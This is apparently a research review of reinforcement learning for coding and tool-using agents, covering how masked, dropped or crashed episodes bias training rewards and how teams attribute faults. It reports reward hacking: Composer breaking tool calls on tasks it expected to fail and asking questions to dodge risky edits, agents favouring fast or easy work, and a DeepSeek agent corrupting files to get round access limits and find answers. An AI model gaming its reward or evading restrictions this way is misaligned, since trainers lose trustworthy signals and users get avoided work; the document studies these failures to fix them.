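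The shaped reward encourages the agent to submit a correct patch before the limit, because the same patch earns half the reward if the agent reaches the limit first. But an agent that has identified its patch as wrong loses nothing by continuing, and may find a better one. The number of turns grew during SWE-Master's stable run, which is consistent with this incentive. In tests, its attempts clustered at 120 to 140 turns, close to the limit of 150.

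The falling reward in the masked run is consistent with more and more attempts running out of budget. However, the formula predicts the share of attempts that hit a limit, and the published curves show only turns, reward and entropy. Turn counts are a poor substitute for that share. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign for terminal agents in which average turns rose from 22 to 30 because a faulty setting had destroyed the agents' summaries of their earlier work. The agents repeated that work, and more of them reached the time limit.

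The formula also can't explain a complete collapse. For a single task, scoring and then masking increases N · e^(−D), where D is the share of attempts that finish. With N at 0.35 and D at 0.8, it starts at about 0.16. Since e^(−D) never exceeds 1, N must stay above about 0.16 as long as the updates follow the expected gradient. If SWE-Master's reward fell further than that, something else contributed, such as noise from small groups or interference between tasks.

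Forced submission is the most serious confound. About 20% of attempts hit a limit and 24.3% of those had working patches, so masking discarded nearly 5% of all attempts even though they had succeeded, and counted them as zeros in the group's mean. The shaped reward gave them half credit. It may have worked because the agent lost reward for failing to submit, or because the model had more successes to learn from. SWE-Master stresses that partial progress had earned nothing, which favours the second explanation.

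### Evidence from other length limits

A tool-using agent provides more direct evidence that masking weakens the incentive to finish. Shang and colleagues tried overlong filtering on their mathematics agent and found no benefit, while the share of attempts that exceeded the length limit rose. They suspect that many of these attempts were stuck in repetition, which masking did not penalize, and they went back to giving overlong attempts a negative reward.

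Experiments with single responses suggest that the effect of filtering out truncated responses depends on how tight the token limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model in stages with increasing limits and found that filtering helped at 8,000 tokens but hurt at 32,000. Without filtering, the model in the last stage wrote shorter answers and still scored higher, especially on programming problems. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, also found that filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens but made little difference at 20,000, where most truncated responses were repeating themselves or failing to stop.

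Penalizing timeouts is easier to justify when the time limit is generous, because the limit then mainly stops attempts that were unlikely to succeed, whereas a short limit often interrupts sound ones. This may help explain why DeepSWE, with a 20-minute timeout, and SWE-Master, with a 90-minute one, reached different conclusions. Even so, nearly a quarter of SWE-Master's unfinished attempts had in fact succeeded.

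Penalties can also be too strong. In *VL Norm* (2025), overlong filtering produced the longest responses of the methods compared, and DAPO's gradual length penalty produced the shortest. Neither method was effective, and *VL Norm* attributes limited exploration to the length penalty.

### The three-way comparison in EasyPPO

The closest later test is by Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with PPO. The model wrote one response of up to 32,768 tokens, so there were no tools or sandboxes in the episode. The three runs treated responses that hit the limit differently:

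| Responses at the limit | Rule in the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for both policy and critic | Score | Repeated collapses in reward |
| Left out for both | Drop before scoring | Nearly all responses eventually hit the limit |
| Left out for the policy only | Score, then mask | Highest reward, but a late spike in cut-off responses |

In the second run, the average reward of completed responses rose while the overall reward stayed low. The formula predicts this failure for dropping, which increases N/D no matter how few attempts finish. Zhou and colleagues derive the same result from the policy gradient, assuming an accurate critic that assigns one value to each prompt. They repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, where leaving out long responses for both networks again led to more cut-offs and lower scores.

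Masking for the policy only is safer because the critic still learns from the unfinished responses. If only 20% of responses finish, with an average reward of 0.5, and the rest get zero reward, an unfinished response is worth 0.1 to the policy, compared with 0.5 under dropping. The incentive to run out of space therefore weakens as more responses run out.

But when Zhou and colleagues used masking for the policy alone on the programming problems, two of three runs collapsed. When they kept the same masking rule but also changed the critic's training so that prompts with erratic rewards no longer dominated its updates, none of three runs collapsed. SWE-Master's version of GRPO has no critic, so this fault can't explain its result. Still, these experiments show that a masked run can collapse for reasons other than the mask, and that a single run per method is weak evidence.

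Zhou and colleagues also trained agents to answer questions through several rounds of web-style search. The best validation score was 41.7% with masking for the policy only and 39.5% without any masking, but scores in both runs later fell to nearly zero. No one seems to have directly repeated SWE-Master's comparison with coding agents in sandboxes yet.

### Rules between masking and scoring

Some teams have settled on compromises. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, gives an attempt at the token or turn limit a reward of −α, includes this in the group's statistics and then masks the attempt. The penalty never reaches the text that earned it, but it lowers the mean and so makes finished attempts look better. In the formula, the price paid for an unfinished attempt becomes

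b = N − α(1 − D).

For example, with N at 0.35, D at 0.8 and α at 0.5, b falls from 0.35 to 0.25. If attempts run out often enough, b becomes negative and the rule starts to favour finishing.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, warns that masking may bias agents towards longer responses. Its trainer discards unfinished attempts only if they pass basic checks, such as one for repeated tool calls, and gives those that fail a negative reward. This should remove the incentive to repeat calls until the budget runs out, but an agent could still gain by making varied, useless calls instead. *AgentOmnia* doesn't compare the rule with any alternative.

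Training can also reward an unfinished attempt according to its estimated value. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) scores how much useful information a search agent had gathered when the system stopped its attempt to save computation. The best of several reward designs credited half of this score early in training and all of it later, possibly because the reduced credit avoids over-rewarding incomplete searches while the agent is still weak. Unlike SWE-Master's half reward, this credit doesn't require a correct answer at the cut-off.

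### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

In a fair test of SWE-Master's result, every run would start from the same model and use the same tasks, limits and number of attempts per task. The harness would tell either all the agents or none of them how many turns remain, because SWE-Master's agents received this information and it may encourage agents to finish. It would also submit and grade the patch at every cut-off, so that all runs count successes the same way.

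The runs would then differ only in how they use those grades. The first would score unfinished attempts as zero and train on them, the second would score them as zero but mask them, and the third would drop them before scoring. The fourth would give unfinished attempts with working patches half reward and train on them, as SWE-Master does, and the fifth would give the same half reward but mask the attempts. If only the fourth run did better than the masked runs, the likely cause would be the training pressure on unfinished attempts. If the fifth did as well as the fourth, the mask probably wouldn't have caused the collapse.

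Masking also leaves fewer attempts in each update, so the researchers would need to top up the batches or compare runs after equal amounts of usable data. They would have to repeat each run several times and record the share of attempts that hit each limit, separately for working and broken patches. The formula predicts that masking will increase this share mainly among attempts with broken patches, because an agent does better by not submitting those.

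## How training teams decide whether the agent caused a fault

SWE-Master masked attempts that ended in a container failure and scored those that ran out of budget. A rule like this requires deciding whether the agent caused the fault in each damaged episode. Software usually has to decide this from an error code or a dead process, but an agent that runs its own code can cause most of the errors that a failing machine can.

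### CANOPY's quarantine rule

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of such a rule. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated everyday applications. Their method, CANOPY, gives an episode a reward of 1 if the applications' final state passes every test and 0 otherwise. In each training step, the model attempted 90 tasks, 32 times each.

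CANOPY scores a broken episode as zero if the agent caused the fault. This covers an infinite loop that runs into a limit, code that uses up the episode's own memory allowance, and requests that corrupt only the episode's own data. If the server attributes the fault to itself, the trainer drops the episode, which Pu and colleagues call quarantine. Typical cases are a worker process that crashes or stops responding, data corruption that spreads between episodes, and a worker that the system kills because a different episode took too much memory.

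The trainer removes quarantined episodes before it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. With rewards of only 0 and 1, a server crash would otherwise look the same as a wrong answer. If k of n attempts succeed, the advantages are

√((n − k)/k) for each success and −√(k/(n − k)) for each failure.

Suppose 31 of 32 attempts succeed and the server crashes during the last one. If the trainer gives the crashed episode a reward of zero, that episode gets an advantage of −5.57 and each success gets +0.18. Masking the crashed episode after the advantages are computed removes the −5.57, but the successes keep their +0.18, which they got only because the crash was counted as a failure by the agent. If the trainer instead drops the episode before computing advantages, the 31 remaining rewards are equal and the group correctly has no effect on training.

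Nearly all groups looked like this by the end of the run. Only about 0.3% of episodes failed in the last step, or roughly nine out of 2,880. If a server fault had affected another 0.3% and those episodes had been scored as zero, the number of apparent failures would have doubled.

Quarantine also needs a way to record that an episode has no valid reward. If a grader can only return a number, a crash is likely to show up as a zero, and the trainer can't distinguish it from a zero for a wrong answer.

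### What wrong attributions reward

Pu and colleagues call the attribution "a serving-layer heuristic, not a proof". They know of no exact way to attribute faults when an agent runs arbitrary code among the environment's own processes.

If the agent causes a crash and the server records it as a server fault, the trainer drops an episode it should have scored as a failure. Dropping is the most accurate treatment of a real server fault, but it is also the most lenient treatment of a crash the agent caused. Suppose the server misattributes a share m of the agent's crashes in this way. On average, a crash is then penalised less than an ordinary failure by m times the group's mean reward. With a mean of 0.6 and m at 10%, the difference is 0.06, before dividing by the standard deviation. But m is an average over many kinds of crash. If the server always misattributes one kind, that kind avoids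 the full penalty of 0.6, so training favours it over the others.

The opposite mistake is to score a server fault as the agent's failure. Pu and colleagues call this direction conservative, which is true in the sense that it can't make the agent look better than it is, but it still affects what the agent learns. If server faults occur at random during tool calls, an agent that makes more calls loses more reward, just as it would under zero scoring. When the server mislabels a tenth of its own faults, this pressure against tool calls is about a tenth as strong as it would be without quarantine.

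Pu and colleagues didn't log how many episodes the rule removed. Even a total would limit how much removing episodes could have distorted the training reward. If 80% of the remaining episodes succeed and the rule removed 1% of all episodes, the success rate across all episodes without faults must lie between 79.2% and 80.2%. If it removed 20%, the range would be 64% to 84%. A count for each training step would also show whether quarantined faults became more common, which would be a warning sign that the agent had learned to cause them.

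The logs show that the run lost no episodes to interrupted text generation, but this doesn't cover the application server. Pu and colleagues propose a more direct test, training again with every quarantined episode scored as a failure, but they haven't run it.

### The effect of a stable server

Runs with comparable recipes levelled off at about 47% of test tasks solved before the team stabilized its server, and reached 73% to 74% afterwards. That difference is larger than the effect of any of the six algorithm changes that Pu and colleagues tested. The most harmful change, splitting each batch into two successive updates, lowered performance by 17.4 points.

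In addition to the quarantine rule, the team's stabilization measures included capping each worker's memory, automatically replacing unhealthy workers, repairing workers after request timeouts and isolating the episodes' data from one another. Pu and colleagues say they can't separate the benefit of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost episodes.

They attribute the earlier plateau to "silent environment corruption". A quarantine rule can only remove faults the server detects, and silent corruption is by definition hard to detect. It can also mislead an agent during an episode that finishes normally. So the better isolation between episodes probably contributed more than the quarantine rule, although the runs weren't a controlled comparison and nobody has tested the two separately.

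### A fixed penalty in software repair

Pu and colleagues handled faults differently when they trained a nine-billion-parameter model to repair software. An episode earned 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 if it failed them. Crashes, timeouts, missing patches and patches that couldn't be applied all earned −0.2, because they thought producing nothing to test should count as worse than producing a wrong patch. They describe the quarantine only for the AppWorld server, so in these runs the agent may have received −0.2 for any crash, whatever caused it.

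Dividing by the standard deviation can make a penalty of 0.2 severe, even though it is small compared with a reward of 1. If 15 of 16 attempts at a hard task produce a wrong patch and one crashes, the mean reward is −0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.048. The crashed episode therefore gets an advantage of −3.87, and each wrong patch gets +0.26. A penalty of 1 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the size of the penalty when no attempt in the group succeeds.

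Groups with no successes are common when tasks are hard. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, about 44% of its groups of 16 episodes contain no success. If infrastructure faults also crash 1% of episodes at random, about 15% of groups contain at least one crash (1 − 0.99¹⁶). In a group that would otherwise have had no effect on training, the crash alone determines what the model learns from that group.

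The penalty gives the agent a reason to submit something before time runs out, which may be worth the extra noise. But an agent with no idea how to fix the bug also gains by submitting any patch that applies. The trained model solved 47.9% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 31.3%, but Pu and colleagues didn't compare the −0.2 penalty with a reward of zero.

### Where other teams draw the line

Other teams mostly sort faults by their symptoms. *ClawGym II* and *EmbodyAgent* both have rules for this, as does *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project on training data for agents that also includes a reinforcement learning run. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox service and the coding agents trained with it. Its system retries many faults instead of scoring them.

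| Project | Counted against the agent | Treated as an outside fault | Treatment of outside faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | Infinite loops, own memory use, damage to own data | Dead workers, faults caused by other episodes | Dropped before scoring |
| Pu and colleagues, software repair | Crashes, timeouts, missing or unusable patches | None described | None described |
| *ClawGym II* | Unfinished work at a timeout, probably | HTTP errors, failed start-ups | Dropped before scoring |
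| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Timeouts, parse errors, memory exhaustion | Temporary sandbox and network errors | Masked |
| Peng and colleagues | Not specified | Crashes from a lack of resources, among others | Retried, with more CPU and memory |
| *EmbodyAgent* | Runtime errors, early failures | Infrastructure errors | Resampled up to three times |

These rules disagree most about timeouts and memory, where the agent and the machine both contribute to the fault.

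### Timeouts

*ClawGym II* stops an episode at an elapsed-time limit but excludes it from training only if there was an explicit sandbox failure. The paper gives no separate score for episodes that time out. It generally grades the files as they are when execution stops, so a timed-out agent would get credit for work it had finished. SWE-Master's forced submission is similar but halves the reward.

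If a timed-out attempt is graded on the work completed so far, the training team doesn't need to determine whether the agent caused the timeout. An agent that has finished most of its work loses little when a slow machine causes the timeout, while an agent stuck in a loop appropriately gets a low grade. This approach works less well for tasks with a single pass-or-fail test, because unfinished work earns nothing.

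In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, an agent has 1,800 seconds to finish an episode, and a timeout earns zero. The number of turns is unlimited, so time is the main limit. An agent can therefore score zero because the cluster was slow. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes. It reports that competition between programs on the same processor core slowed sandboxes by 45.2% until a change in scheduling reduced this to 17.3%. With a 45% slowdown, work that takes 1,300 seconds on a quiet machine would take almost 1,900 and exceed the limit.

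Even if the load is unrelated to the agent's behaviour, these false timeouts penalize only plans that come close to the time limit. An episode that needs 300 seconds would finish in time despite any plausible slowdown. Measuring processor time instead of elapsed time would better distinguish timeouts caused by load from those caused by the agent, except for commands that spend most of their time waiting for the network.

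Some trainers also discard episodes that span too many model updates. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) does this to avoid training on data from old versions of the model. How long an episode lasts depends on both the agent and the cluster.

### Memory

The same command can count as the agent's fault in one project and as an infrastructure problem in another. *OpenThoughts-Agent* gives each sandbox about two gigabytes of memory and scores an episode as zero if it runs out. Pu and colleagues allow six gigabytes in their software-repair runs. A test suite that needs four gigabytes would fail in the first system and run normally in the second, even though the agent did the same thing in both, because the designers chose different limits.

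When a sandbox crashes for lack of resources, Peng and colleagues' system retries it with more CPU and memory. This is the right response if the original limit was too low for the task, and it keeps the agent from being penalized for running a demanding but sensible test suite.

If the agent's code is wasteful, automatically increasing the sandbox's memory hides the problem. Suppose one method loads a whole dataset into memory and succeeds 70% of the time when there is enough memory, while another reads the data in pieces and succeeds 65% of the time on any machine. Training with these increases favours the first method, which would always fail on a user's machine with the original limit. If a retry also lets the agent choose its actions again, an agent that crashes a bad attempt gets another chance, as it does under any rule that restarts episodes.

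Sandboxes in this system also restart because they run on spot machines, which cost less but which the cloud provider can take back at short notice. Peng and colleagues estimate that running 128 sandboxes for 240 hours costs $673 on spot machines, compared with $3,362 at normal prices. They argue that spot machines suit sandboxes because the system can recreate a lost sandbox. But the new sandbox starts from the original image, without the files the agent had changed. Unless the system saves those files, long episodes are more likely to be lost than short ones, and using spot machines makes these losses more frequent.

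### Malformed code and oversized episodes

Some systems treat errors that are clearly the agent's as if they came from outside. *EmbodyAgent* samples from its model with some randomness during training, which occasionally produces Python code that can't be parsed. The system discards this code and lets the model rewrite it up to twice before the simulated robot moves. If 10% of the model's programs can't be parsed and each try is independent, all three tries fail only one time in a thousand. Training therefore gives the model little reward for making fewer syntax errors. The system keeps runtime errors in the episode because their messages are useful feedback.

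The project also saves memory by replacing failed episodes whose accumulated context exceeds a million tokens, up to three in each group. Successful episodes of that length are kept, so a habit that produces them gets credit when it works, while many of its failures are removed from training. There is no sign that the agent exploited this. In tests without resampling, the median number of model calls per episode fell from 36 before reinforcement learning to 11 afterwards.

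*EmbodyAgent*'s reward assigns −0.2 to a failure within the first 50 simulator steps, to stop the agent from giving up early. An undetected infrastructure fault at the start of an episode would incur the same penalty. But *EmbodyAgent* discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A fault therefore can't be the only cause of reward differences in a group where all the other attempts fail, though it can in the software-repair runs of Pu and colleagues. In *EmbodyAgent*, a fault can still be the only cause if all the other attempts succeed.

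*ClawGym II* has a comparable gap. It trains agents through existing harnesses, one of which prompts the model for a new response after a malformed tool call. The trainer deletes the abandoned responses, and it discards the whole episode if there are too many abandoned branches, on the grounds that the model was probably stuck in repeated or failed generation. But getting stuck is a failure of the agent, and discarding these episodes means training does nothing to discourage it.

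The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a narrower way to assign responsibility. Its reward penalizes a failed tool call if the call had missing or incorrect parameters, which the system can check in the text the model wrote. A lost connection doesn't meet that condition. The same approach wouldn't work for a crash caused by a valid command.

### Crashes that involve other episodes

The hardest cases are those where a harmless-looking command crashes a machine. Huang and colleagues report that one agent searched every file on its system for some text, starting from the root directory. Reading one special file, which exposes information about the kernel (the core of the operating system), triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine in a security exercise, but it ran the attack in its own container and crashed the kernel there.

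Containers share their host's kernel, and one of DeepSeek's machines can hold up to 3,200 containers. A kernel crash can therefore destroy thousands of episodes, only one of which contains the command responsible. Dropping them all removes the one failure that the agent caused, while scoring them all as zero mixes one correct penalty with thousands of false ones. To apply the rule of Pu and colleagues correctly, the server would have to identify the episode that caused the crash from the records of a machine that is no longer running.

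Knowing what caused a crash doesn't always settle how to score the episode. For example, an agent might search too many files and read one that triggers a kernel bug, crashing the machine. The crash wouldn't have happened without the search, but searching too many files is usually just slow, and most users' machines won't have the bug, so there is little reason to teach the agent to avoid the command. However, if the trainer dropped every such episode, the agent would have no reason to stop crashing machines. Fixing the kernel or blocking access to the file avoids both problems.

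A quarantine rule can also hide misconduct. DeepSeek's agents sometimes looked for answers in files that the platform had left in the sandbox. After the engineers restricted access, one agent tried to get around this by swapping the contents of two files at a low level. The swap damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. If the trainer recorded only a storage failure, it would drop the episode and not penalize the attempt to cheat.

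### KAT-Coder's audit

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes infrastructure problems that the team first mistook for problems with the learning algorithm. Training runs crashed, or the reward rose only slowly, and the team spent considerable effort trying new settings and variants of the algorithm. It then examined a sample of early episodes and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

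The first of two main causes was a lack of disk space. Training needs many large container images, and at busy times they filled about 95% of the disk space on the sandbox machines. The machines then deleted old images almost continuously, which slowed the sandboxes so much that timeouts invalidated 6% to 7% of all episodes. The team changed the system to remove images early if it was unlikely to need them again. Disk usage fell to about 60%, and the share of episodes invalidated by timeouts fell below 1%.

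The second cause was that some environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, overrode the system's configuration when a remote sandbox was set up. Certain graders then used the wrong settings and returned the wrong verdict. This affected another 6% to 7% of samples until a fix brought the rate below 1%.

No rule for crashes and timeouts could have caught those wrong verdicts, because the grader finished normally and returned a valid-looking reward. KAT-Coder-V2.5 uses a critic, but the consequences are easiest to see in a group-relative method. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail and the grader gets 6.5% of its verdicts wrong. At least one attempt then appears to succeed in about 42% of such groups (1 − 0.935⁸). If exactly one does, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and training strongly reinforces a wrong solution.

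Amazon's training system had a similar limit. According to Yan and colleagues, it resampled the infrastructure failures that it detected. It would have missed failed commands that the team's older tool software reported as successes.

In KAT-Coder's training, faulty feedback fell below 2% after the repairs and collapses became about ten times rarer, but the report doesn't give the number of collapses. The team also introduced a new kind of critic and trained with a wider range of harnesses, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes. Still, the team had already tried adjusting the algorithm, and that hadn't solved the problem. The before-and-after figures for disk space and wrong verdicts also show specific faults that would have harmed training under any of the scoring rules.

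Testing an environment before training can prevent some of these faults. KAT-Coder's system for building coding tasks accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests run and the results are the same each time. A successful exit code isn't enough, since a test command can finish without error even when it finds no tests.

### Repairs that keep the episode intact

Other repairs happen while an episode is running. *VenusRL* (2026) describes a system that trains agents on shared machines and treats running out of memory as recoverable. The system admits new sandboxes only while expected memory use stays below a limit, and in practice memory very rarely runs out. When it does, the system copies the affected sandbox's full memory to another machine and continues there after about 2.7 seconds.

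Unlike the retry with more memory that Peng and colleagues describe, moving the sandbox to another machine keeps the agent's work, so the system doesn't have to sample its actions again. The move delays the agent by a few seconds but otherwise neither helps nor harms it. This method suits a machine that is full because it hosts too many sandboxes. But a program that never stops requesting memory would eventually exhaust the second machine too, so each sandbox still needs its own memory limit.

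DeepSeek's earlier system needed a log of past commands to recover episodes when a training job lost its GPUs, because the harness ran inside the job and stopped with it. Huang and colleagues explain that since DeepSeek-V4.1, the harness has run on the sandbox platform instead. While the job is down, the platform can pause the sandbox to free its memory. When the job returns, it reconnects to the episode, whose state is still intact.

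The platform also runs several copies of services that agents depend on, such as the mirrors they install software packages from. If one copy fails, the network redirects requests to the others within seconds. Huang and colleagues explain that outages can make agents fail their tasks and so corrupt the rewards. An agent that can't install a package will usually see an ordinary error message, and the episode's final status wouldn't show that the service was at fault.

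Faults can also occur between the model and the harness. *ClawGym II* found that some harnesses read tool calls piece by piece as the model writes them and occasionally cut off a correct call. In the record, this looks like a malformed call by the model. The project now reads each response in one pass after it is complete. It also waits until no new records are arriving before assembling an episode, since some harnesses keep working in the background after reporting that they have finished.

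KAT-Coder's training record was itself unreliable because the system had converted the model's tokens to text and back, which doesn't always produce the same tokens. This affected roughly 40% of samples in tasks with about 200 turns. In those samples, the trainer was adjusting the probability of token sequences the model hadn't generated. The solution was to save the original tokens and use them directly, which *ClawGym II* also does.

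### Adding faults on purpose

KAT-Coder's team deliberately added faults to its training data while removing accidental ones from its sandboxes. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, the added faults include missing software packages, commands that fail temporarily, shortened output and confusing logs. The team wanted to teach the agent to keep diagnosing the problem instead of stopping at the first error.

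The two efforts are compatible because an agent can learn to respond sensibly to a failed command, but it can't learn anything useful from a correct patch that the grader marks as wrong. A team that adds the faults itself can choose how often they occur and doesn't have to infer afterwards whether the agent caused them. The report doesn't compare agents trained with and without these added faults, so their benefit remains untested.

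## Observed avoidance: broken tool calls and a preference for fast actions

A malformed tool call is one of the easiest faults to attribute, because the mistake is in the text the model wrote. If a trainer discards episodes with malformed calls anyway, the theory predicts that the agent will learn to make them when it is likely to fail. According to its developers, a commercial coding model learned to do this.

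### Composer's broken tool calls

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published by Cursor in March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' use of it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours.

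At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in training as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem, how often it occurred or how much the fix reduced it. Their results for Composer 1.5 cover this kind of training as a whole, which increased the persistence of the model's edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

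Cursor describes the broken calls as deliberate, which is an interpretation. Hard tasks may need more complicated calls, so Composer may have made more mistakes on them from the start, and discarding the examples would have left those mistakes unpenalized. If Composer learned the behaviour, broken calls should have become more common on hard tasks during training and rarer on easy ones, where a broken call gives up an above-average reward. Cursor hasn't published either rate.

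### Why hard tasks would be affected first

Composer resembles the agent in the earlier example that crashed attempts it expected to fail. That agent could gain by avoiding hard tasks outright only if different tasks shared a baseline. A user's request normally gets only one attempt, so Cursor couldn't compare it with other attempts at the same task. Cursor doesn't describe its baseline, but an average over many requests would have given Composer an incentive to avoid hard tasks.

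Negative rewards create the same incentive even without a baseline. Suppose a satisfied user gives a reward of +1 and a dissatisfied one −1. A task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a discarded example contributes zero. Scoring broken calls as zero wouldn't have solved the problem either, since zero is better than −0.6. To remove the incentive, the reward for a broken call must be no higher than the reward for an ordinary failure.

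With a shared baseline, the avoidance can also spread to easier tasks. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of task, with success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and rewards of 1 and 0. The average is 50%, so the agent gains by breaking its calls on the two hardest kinds. This raises the average of the remaining episodes to 70%, which makes the 50% tasks worth avoiding. Without those, the average is 80%, which makes the 70% tasks worth avoiding as well. Eventually the agent attempts only the easiest tasks and has a recorded success rate of 90%.

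Training can encourage discarded calls only indirectly, but Composer's case suggests that this pressure can be strong enough to matter. A model can also easily produce a malformed call by accident, since one missing bracket can be enough.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because they notice when the model doesn't do what they asked. But the discard rule kept users' complaints about broken tool calls out of training.

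### Asking questions to avoid risky edits

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

The incentive was similar in this case, although no tool failed and Cursor didn't discard the episodes. Asking a question had a roughly fixed value, so Composer gained by asking whenever an edit was worth less. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward kept this incentive from ever reversing, however rarely Composer edited.

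Cursor counted broken calls as failures, but it couldn't do the same for every question, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. The two cases show that an agent penalized for one way of avoiding a task may find another.

### Episodes that finish too late

Some training systems drop episodes in which nothing has gone wrong. *StaleFlow* (2026) describes a technique in which the system starts more episodes than it needs and stops waiting once enough have finished. This saves time but filters out the slowest episodes.

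*T1*, the project on terminal agents, starts 560 trials for a batch of 512 and cancels the rest once the batch is full. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561 trials (8.6%). This loss did not show in the team's count of completed batches because every batch was full.

The cancelled trials came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. *T1* doesn't measure the resulting bias, but the bias could be large. If one hard kind of task made up 15% of the submitted trials and accounted for all 48 cancellations, its share of the training batch would fall to about 7%.

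In the formula, cancelling a trial is the same as dropping it before scoring, so the agent gains by finishing quickly when it will succeed and carrying on when it will fail.

The average number of tool-call turns taken by *T1*'s agent roughly doubled during training, from 10.4 to about 20.7, and then levelled off. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent averaged 94.4 turns, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning. The reward counted how many tests the agent's work passed, which may have encouraged longer attempts and outweighed any pressure to finish quickly.

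On six unsolved tasks the team examined, the agent ran for 164 to 473 turns before timing out. The formula predicts this if long failures go unpenalized, but an agent that couldn't solve the tasks might behave the same way. A run without cancellations would help distinguish the two explanations. The team has kept the technique because it saves time and is working on a way to continue unfinished trials in later batches.

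### Short episodes in the first batches

A milder form of this bias appears in asynchronous training, where the system keeps generating episodes while the trainer updates the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short responses finish first and dominate the earliest batches. DeepSeek can discard some of these early short samples, and it limits how many episodes from each dataset run at once.

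The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different solution. Before the first update, the system generates several times as many episodes as a batch needs, which gives the long ones time to finish. The report warns that the model might otherwise learn a spurious connection between length and reward.

If the system doesn't cancel any episodes, this bias should be temporary. Once the first long episodes have finished, later ones arrive as often as the system starts them, with a delay. But a habit the model picks up from the early batches could last longer.

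### Faster but worse machine-learning programs

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give the clearest evidence of an agent shifting towards faster actions. They used PPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on data-science competition tasks from Kaggle. The model wrote a program that trained a predictor, and the reward depended on how well the predictor did on held-out data.

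In one task, the agent had to write a program to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed. The running time of its programs fell drastically during training. The agent settled on logistic regression, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower random forest scored 0.65.

Yang and colleagues explain this by how often each kind of program reaches the trainer. If program x takes time Δt_x, they estimate that the number of samples collected in a period T is

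n_x ≈ π(x | s) · T / Δt_x.

A one-second program would then supply 100 times as many samples as an equally likely program that takes 100 seconds. Their correction, the duration-aware gradient, multiplies each action's contribution by its running time:

∇J = E[ Σₖ Δtₖ · ∇log π(aₖ | sₖ) · Â ].

The two running times cancel, so fast and slow programs again count in proportion to their probability. In practice, the trainer divides Δtₖ by the average running time in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large.

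With this change, the agent found slower but better solutions. In the plotted example, it used gradient boosting, which takes more compute, and scored 0.67 instead of 0.62. Across 12 tasks, the best solutions improved by 3.85% on average. Running times still tended to fall during training, and Yang and colleagues say this is because good programs are often fast.

### What the duration correction leaves open

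The correction seems to help, but its explanation is incomplete. The estimate of n_x holds if machines divide their time among programs according to the policy. If each machine instead runs one program to completion before picking another, the number of completed runs depends only on how often the policy chooses each program. With equally likely programs of 1 and 100 seconds, a machine completes on average one run of each every 101 seconds.

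Slow programs are lost from the training data if the system cuts them off. The algorithm in the paper starts several times more programs than it needs and updates the model when enough have finished. If the system discards the rest, a program reaches the trainer only if it finishes before the cut-off, and the probability of that isn't generally proportional to 1/Δt. The exact correction would divide each program's contribution by this probability. When the probability is zero, no weighting can help because there are no samples to weight.

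As with restarted episodes, a skewed sample doesn't automatically change what the policy prefers. If the critic is accurate, logistic regression has a negative advantage whenever the random forest is better, so sampling logistic regression more often also lowers its probability more often.

The penalty for failure may explain more of the shift. An invalid solution earned about −10, while valid ones generally earned between −1 and 1. If a timed-out program counts as invalid, a random forest that times out once in a thousand runs loses about 0.011 in expected reward, slightly more than its 0.01 advantage over logistic regression. Complicated programs also have more ways to crash. The theory predicts that a large penalty for faults will have this effect even if fast programs aren't overrepresented in training.

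Another experiment in the paper suggests that failures mattered. Giving programs partial credit for steps such as loading the data improved the best solutions by 22% on average, far more than the duration correction did. To find out how much of the preference for speed came from timeouts, researchers would need to record how often each kind of program timed out and repeat the training with a smaller penalty.

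### Separating selection from learned behaviour

If fewer long episodes appear in the training data, the agent may have learned to work faster, or the system may have stopped waiting for slow episodes. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* by examining a model that isn't being updated.

One study examines asynchronous training, in which some episodes come from older versions of the model. A simple filter rejects the oldest episodes first. With this filter, the average training reward on mathematics problems rose above that of a synchronous run, in which the trainer waits for every episode. But part of the higher reward may reflect easier data, because the filter tends to reject harder problems. In a separate test with a fixed model, the problems it solved least often tended to have the oldest episodes. Learning can't explain this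 pattern, because the model didn't change.

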